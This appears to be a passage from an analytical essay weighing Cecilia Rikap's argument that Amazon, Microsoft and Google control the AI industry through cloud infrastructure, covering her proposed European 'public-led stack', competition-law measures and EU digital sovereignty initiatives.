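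Some of these other suppliers depend on the companies they compete with. Microsoft provided 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, because Azure was short of chips and rented CoreWeave's. Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave and has promised to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. Oracle faces a different risk, because a very large part of its expected growth depends on a single customer. Still, a laboratory that can choose between Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX can train and run its models without any particular one of Rikap's three companies, and probably without all three.

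An AI developer will find it harder to replace the three clouds as sales channels than as suppliers of computing power. *The real winners of the AI Race*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, examined a small group of AI start-ups and found that ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft and Google to train and run their models, and nine sold through them. Rikap explains that customers like to buy models from a cloud's catalogue because the models work with the services they already use there, they get one bill, and they can often count the purchase towards a minimum amount they have promised to spend with the provider. Oracle and CoreWeave can supply a developer with chips, but they have fewer business customers than the three clouds.

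Anthropic's accounts show that the share of its sales made through the clouds grew to nearly half, even as it spread its computing over more suppliers. OpenAI depends on the clouds less because so many people pay for ChatGPT directly. But when Microsoft gave up exclusivity, OpenAI gained permission to sell through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well. A new developer without a famous app would find it hard to reach large companies except through the clouds.

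### What would count against the thesis?

In *Im KI-Goldrausch triumphiert die Cloud* (September 2026), Rikap argued that the power of Amazon, Microsoft and Google grows whichever AI models succeed. On her account, a laboratory's success strengthens the clouds, and so does its defeat by a cheaper rival. Her claim could still be proved wrong. The clouds are like the owner of a shopping centre, who profits whichever shop does best unless the shops move out or the shoppers stop coming. The clouds could likewise lose power if AI developers moved elsewhere or customers stopped using their models.

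Developers have already begun to leave the three clouds, at least for training and running their models, but Rikap's later wording makes this hard to use as evidence against her claim. In her August 2026 paper, she writes that it seems impossible to build digital products that do not eventually depend on the cloud, whether to rent computing or to run and sell the result. By that standard, a developer that trains and runs its models elsewhere but lists them on AWS is still dependent. The claim would be easier to test if she specified how much business a developer would lose by leaving.

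CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025) argues that AI looks competitive because there are many diverse models, investors fund many kinds of developer, and open-weight models make entry easier. Rikap could accept all of this and reply that the models still run in the same clouds. Cloud profits are another way to test this view. If she is right, the clouds should keep a good share of the money as models multiply, but their margins should shrink if competition reaches them too.

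The margins so far support Rikap's argument. She reports that Google Cloud's revenue grew by 82 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and that its operating margin rose by 15 percentage points to 36 per cent. Parekh reports that AWS's sales grew by 39 per cent in the third quarter and its operating income by 55 per cent. These figures cover ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and come from a period of shortage, when almost anyone with chips to rent could charge a good price.

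A fall in AI spending would be a harder test. Peck (2026) reported in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* that the American build-out averages 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, more than the railways or electrification took. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was minus $42.4 billion in its October results. Google's was also negative in July. Rikap replies that Google is in a different position from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are burning cash while they look for a profitable business model. The contrast is less sharp than she makes it, because Anthropic has promised to spend heavily on Google's cloud until 2033. If the laboratories ran out of money, Google Cloud would lose some of its largest customers.

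The cloud companies would still have to pay for the data centres. Google Cloud's margin is 36 per cent, so it spends $64 for every $100 it takes in. If none of those costs fell, losing 36 per cent of its revenue would wipe out the profit. Some costs, such as electricity, would fall, but the chips would keep losing value whether or not anyone rented them. A crash would therefore hurt the companies that built the data centres, so "heads I win, tails I win" is wrong if it means they profit in every case.

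Rikap's thesis, however, is about control, and a company can gain control while losing money if its rivals lose more. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the cloud owners can survive short-term losses because they have so much money. Amazon also earns income from its shops, Google from advertising and Microsoft from office software. CoreWeave has no comparable business, and Oracle has less to fall back on than the three. After a crash, the three might buy their competitors' data centres cheaply and end up with a larger share of a smaller market.

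A crash would also leave machines idle, and their owners would cut prices. Big discounts make it worthwhile for a customer to rewrite its software and leave its cloud provider. If computing became cheap and customers still stayed with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on worse terms, Rikap would have much better evidence of control than a boom can provide.

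## Why do states and universities depend on the clouds, and what does Rikap propose?

Like start-ups, universities rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google because few of them can afford enough of their own. Governments could afford it, but have mostly rented as well. Rikap objects that people who only rent a technology lose the ability to understand it and to decide what it should do. She wants them to regain digital sovereignty. Her policy brief *A Progressive Roadmap for Expanding European Digital Sovereignty* (Rikap, 2025) defines this as states and their people having democratic control of the technologies they need to live and govern themselves. She wrote it for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a think tank close to Europe's social democrats.

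### Public research on rented machines

Researchers can get cloud credits too. In 2018, the last year with public figures, AWS made 387 research grants in credits to 216 organisations, according to Rikap's Common Wealth report. The University of California received 49 and Harvard 32, together about a fifth of the total. AWS also agreed to run joint calls for research proposals with Argentina's CONICET, Brazil's National Council for Scientific and Technological Development and the Pontifical Catholic University of Peru. Rikap points out that Latin American companies tend to adopt new technology late, while the region's leading research groups work at the frontier of their fields.

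CONICET is one of Rikap's employers, and she has criticised Amazon for years. This suggests that such an agreement gives Amazon only limited influence over researchers. But Rikap is concerned about research that needs Amazon's machines, and her own work does not need them.

The credits are fairly weak evidence of control. The figures give the number of grants but not their value, and they predate the current AI boom. The credits probably explain how scientists get used to AWS's tools better than who decides what AI research is about.

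Rikap has better evidence that universities and companies share researchers. She examined presentations at 14 leading AI conferences between 2012 and 2020, and found around 100 universities and public research bodies with scholars who also worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta. A professor with two jobs keeps the university's prestige and access to its students, and the company benefits from both. But a university counts even if it has only one such scholar, so the figure measures how widespread the practice is, not how much of the research it affects.

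She also notes that Google had nine of the 39 members of the organising committee of NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, and argues that such seats let companies decide which papers are accepted. That overstates the committee's power, because thousands of reviewers assess the papers without seeing the authors' names. Companies can still influence research by owning the computing power that the most ambitious experiments need.

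In the FEPS brief, Rikap recommends that institutions with European funding refuse Big Tech's money and services for their research. A laboratory that did so today might have to drop projects for lack of computing power, so the rule would be practical only once a public alternative existed.

### Why more supercomputers would not be enough

In *Does Europe Really Have a Plan for Tech Sovereignty?*, Rikap and Stan (2026) counted 3,609 agreements on AI or cloud technology between EU member states and Amazon, Microsoft or Google. They were worth €10.8 billion, an average of about €3 million each, and more than two-thirds were with Microsoft. Chinese technology companies had 144 agreements. The count includes memoranda of understanding, which often don't commit anyone to buy anything, and it gives no figure for European suppliers. But it shows that governments were signing more of these agreements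 while they talked about sovereignty, with the fastest growth in 2024 and 2025.

Europe has tried to build alternatives, such as Gaia-X, which France and Germany launched in 2020 to link many providers through common standards instead of creating one large European cloud. Rikap thinks this design cannot win customers from Amazon because a decentralised network is less convenient and takes more skill to use than AWS, where a small company has to learn only one set of rules.

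The EU's "AI factories" are public supercomputers with support for companies that want to train models. In *Europe Needs an EC-Led AI Plan for the People and the Planet*, Rikap put their budget at €3.3 billion up to 2027 and noted that Microsoft had announced it would invest $4.7 billion over two years in Italy alone. But she considers the money a secondary problem. Suppose a start-up in Lyon trains a model on a public supercomputer to read X-rays. The hospitals that might buy it already keep their records and software in Azure, so the start-up sells it through Azure's marketplace and pays Microsoft to run it there. Microsoft then earns money every time a hospital uses a model whose training the public paid for.

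This is the most persuasive part of her criticism, because developers have found customers harder to move off the three clouds than training.

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

Rikap's most dramatic example of dependence is the International Criminal Court. In the FEPS brief, she writes that its work was "completely paralysed" after Microsoft closed the court's account at the US government's request. Her source is a blog post from May 2025, and she greatly overstates what happened.

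The US government sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. The Associated Press reported in May that he had lost his Microsoft email. Microsoft said in June that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying so, but the court kept holding hearings, which it could hardly have done if its work had been paralysed.

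The real case is still worrying, because an American company cut off an international court official whom Washington wanted to punish. But the problem is more one of jurisdiction than of size. Breaking up Microsoft would not have protected Khan, because a small American email provider would have faced the same sanctions law. A provider outside American jurisdiction might have protected him.

Microsoft had already tried to reassure European governments. Rikap and Stan recount that in April 2025 it promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to give European partners access to back-up copies of its code. It is unclear whether either promise would help an individual official who is under sanctions.

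### The public-led stack

Rikap's alternative is a "public-led stack", a set of public services that would cover everything from data centres to finished software. It has five parts:

- public data centres and other physical infrastructure
- a marketplace where developers can sell or share computing services
- open-source AI models and platforms that anyone can build on
- a research agency that develops and updates the technology
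- public purchasing that guarantees demand.

The start-up in Lyon could then adapt a public model on public machines and sell the result in the public marketplace. The hospitals would buy it there, because Rikap wants all public purchasing of digital products to go through the stack. Private companies would compete to supply applications, while the underlying services stayed public. She suggests the stack could start with a single sector, such as healthcare or education.

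A publicly funded but autonomous body would govern it. Its members would come from trade unions, independent civil society groups, the research agency and the contributing governments, with staggered terms to retain experience. Part of the money would come from taxes on digital services and levies on large platforms that collect data for free.

Rikap's inspirations for the research agency are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and INRIA, France's institute for digital science. In her 2024 report she argued that no university could build a large AI model alone, since OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had listed 276 employees as authors. The agency would need a clear purpose, processing power, public data, adequate pay and enough experienced staff. Unlike CERN, it would employ many social scientists and consult users such as hospitals and schools about what to build.

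The comparison with CERN shows that countries can share very expensive scientific equipment for decades. It is less helpful on recruitment, because few companies compete with CERN for particle physicists, whereas a public AI laboratory would have to attract people from some of the richest companies in the world. Rikap doesn't estimate the cost of "adequate pay", which could be the most expensive item on her list.

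Much of the plan comes from *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty*, a December 2024 white paper that she wrote with the technology critic Paris Marx and others. The FEPS brief also takes the paper's proposal that large technology companies share the data they extract from Europe with a public agency. Another proposal would give states a "golden share", which can outvote all other shares in certain circumstances, in those companies' European subsidiaries.

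### Could competition law do the job?

Rikap supports some break-ups, but she doesn't expect them to solve the problem. She considers some digital services natural monopolies because one large provider is more efficient than several small ones. Her clearest example is the search engine, which improves as more people use it. She also argues that companies can keep sharing data after a break-up, as Alibaba and its former payments business, Ant Group, have done in China. She wants regulators to look at whole networks of companies instead of one market at a time.

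Her argument from natural monopoly fits search better than AI or the cloud. Many companies offer competing AI models, and the cloud has three large providers. A court that orders a break-up can also forbid the separated companies to share data. The example of Alibaba and Ant therefore shows how a badly supervised separation can fail, which is a reason to supervise separations better.

There is also a good case for measures short of a break-up. The Financial Times opinion article *Cloud computing is too important to be left to the Big Three* lists practices that authorities in Europe, the United States, Australia and Japan have documented, including bundling and technical barriers to switching. The EU's Data Act deals with some of them. Since September 2025 it has given cloud customers a right to switch with no more than two months' notice, normally followed by a transition of up to 30 days.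 From January 2027 it bans all switching charges. It also requires providers to make their services easier to connect and replace, but it cannot remove the cost of rewriting software.

In June 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the most powerful platforms, even though the two services fall short of the law's numerical thresholds. According to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*, the Commission cited lock-in and high switching costs, and found that AI tools and networks of partners had become decisive in companies' choice of cloud. This reasoning is close to the analysis of whole networks that Rikap had asked for. If the Commission confirms its view, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply.

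In March 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted voluntary commitments from Amazon and Microsoft instead of opening a formal investigation. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October the two companies had connected their data centres directly to Google's and were offering AI tools that help customers move. The CMA still wants managing logins across several clouds to be easier for customers, and it has not ruled out a full investigation.

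The CMA has also proposed putting Microsoft's business software, including Windows and Office, under its strictest rules. It wants to examine how Microsoft licenses this software to rival clouds, because a company that relies on Windows may choose Azure if running Windows elsewhere costs more. Microsoft disputes the CMA's view. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

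These measures would mainly help customers move between the three clouds. A hospital that left Azure for Google Cloud might pay less, but it would still depend on an American company. Rikap is right that competition law alone won't create a public provider. But a public provider would need the same switching rules, because without them customers would find it too expensive to move.

### Cost, chips, speed and surveillance

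Rikap admits that her stack would have "substantial" costs, but gives no estimate. She proposes that countries share the bill and tax the technology companies. One of her precedents, a digital tax in the Argentine province of Buenos Aires, raised $14.5 million between 2021 and 2024. A European tax could raise far more, since in 2018 the Commission expected about €5 billion a year from a 3 per cent tax on digital revenues. Raising twice that amount every year for ten years would pay for half of the €200 billion that the Commission now thinks Europe needs to invest in data centres by 2036. Rikap's plan would need only part of that total, because her stack would exist alongside private clouds, but it would also have to fund the models, the marketplace and the research agency.

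Guaranteed demand is risky because companies sheltered from global competition may become uncompetitive, as RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* warns about the EU's plans. Rikap's answer is to have applications compete, but public customers would have no alternative to the underlying marketplace. A hospital unhappy with it could complain to the governing body but could not leave. Rikap doesn't explain what should happen if the public service is worse than Amazon's.

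On chips, Rikap accepts that Europe has little chance of catching up with Nvidia or TSMC in the short or medium term. She proposes that European institutions buy chips together to get better terms. That might lower the price, but the stack would still run on American designs, and she has no plan for what to do if the US government restricted sales of those chips.

Rikap and Stan reject the idea that public servants should be judged by how fast they work. In an earlier article, *Enclosing the internet*, Rikap conceded that Europe would probably never catch up at the frontier of cloud technology, but thought it should still try. A public stack could build on open-weight models, so it would not need to lead the field to be useful. It would need to keep up well enough that doctors and teachers did not have much worse tools than everyone else.

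A public cloud with millions of medical records could also be used for surveillance. Rikap's main safeguard is to put it under an autonomous regional body, so that no single government controls it. She also wants an international ban on using digital technology for surveillance, and she wants citizens to give informed permission before anyone uses their data. Yet governments would have seats on the governing body, which she says should use digital technology to "sense" people's interests. She doesn't name a court or inspector that could stop an unlawful search.

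#### How much would Europe gain from AI?

Rikap also doubts that wider use of AI would make Europe much richer. She cites a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by less than 0.53 per cent in total over ten years. He estimated the share of work that AI could profitably take over and multiplied it by the expected savings.

By late 2026 those inputs are out of date. Acemoglu based his estimate of the savings on experiments with early AI assistants, while current systems can carry out long tasks with little help. If AI could do three times as much of the work and save twice as much on each task, his method would give about 3.2 per cent. That is only an illustration, but it shows how much his result depends on what AI could do when he made the forecast. The ten years are not over, so the total gain is not yet known.

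A larger gain would weaken Rikap's case for restricting AI to socially necessary uses, because Europe would give up more by restricting it. But it would also strengthen her case against dependence, because more of the economy would run on rented AI.

### What Europe has done so far

In March 2026 the European Commission announced EURO-3C, a €75 million project to link cloud services with the computing inside telephone networks. The Spanish telephone company Telefónica leads the project. Its *Europe takes a decisive step towards digital sovereignty* (2026) describes nine trial uses and more than 70 sites in over 13 countries, which puts the budget at roughly €1 million per site. Telefónica's digital chief told Davies (2026), in *Europe unites to build sovereign cloud and AI infrastructure*, that it would be very difficult for Europe to create a giant cloud provider from scratch.

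EURO-3C therefore connects services that already exist, as Gaia-X tried to do. Rikap's objection to Gaia-X also applies to EURO-3C, because customers would still need one convenient place to find and buy software. MediaLaws' *The EURO-3C initiative* reports similar doubts about whether the project can offer an alternative to American providers, given their lead and the cost of switching.

The Commission's larger plan, the Tech Sovereignty Package of June 2026, would sort cloud services for public bodies into four tiers. Jahangir (2026) reported in *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* that the strictest tier would effectively exclude providers subject to foreign jurisdiction, and that the Commission thinks only 1 per cent of public services need it. But Rikap and Stan argue that even this tier leaves room for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because an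 American-owned subsidiary in Europe could qualify as long as it was formally under separate control there.

Their objection follows from Rikap's theory, in which formal independence is weak evidence of who is in charge. The theory also gives reason to doubt a simple rule on ownership. S3NS, a French cloud provider owned by the defence company Thales, would pass a test of European ownership. But it runs on Google's technology, and Google's hold over it is a good example of what Rikap calls control beyond ownership.

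Rikap and Stan welcome parts of the package, including its preference for open-source software and its plan for governments to share cloud capacity. Verdi, Colville and Wierzbicka share Rikap and Stan's main worry. In their policy brief *Exit Strategy*, they call for stricter safeguards so that the package does not benefit the foreign companies that already dominate. Ströbele Romero (2026) wrote in November, in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, that the Commission was now concentrating on industrial uses of AI instead of developing powerful European models. That takes the Commission further from Rikap's plan, which depends on public models.

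Some public bodies have moved faster. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft's software with open-source programs, and the European Parliament has said it will replace Google with the French search engine Qwant as its default. These decisions reduce the use of particular American products, but they don't create the shared marketplace that Rikap wants. The package doesn't require governments to buy from a public provider, so American companies could still compete for most government contracts.
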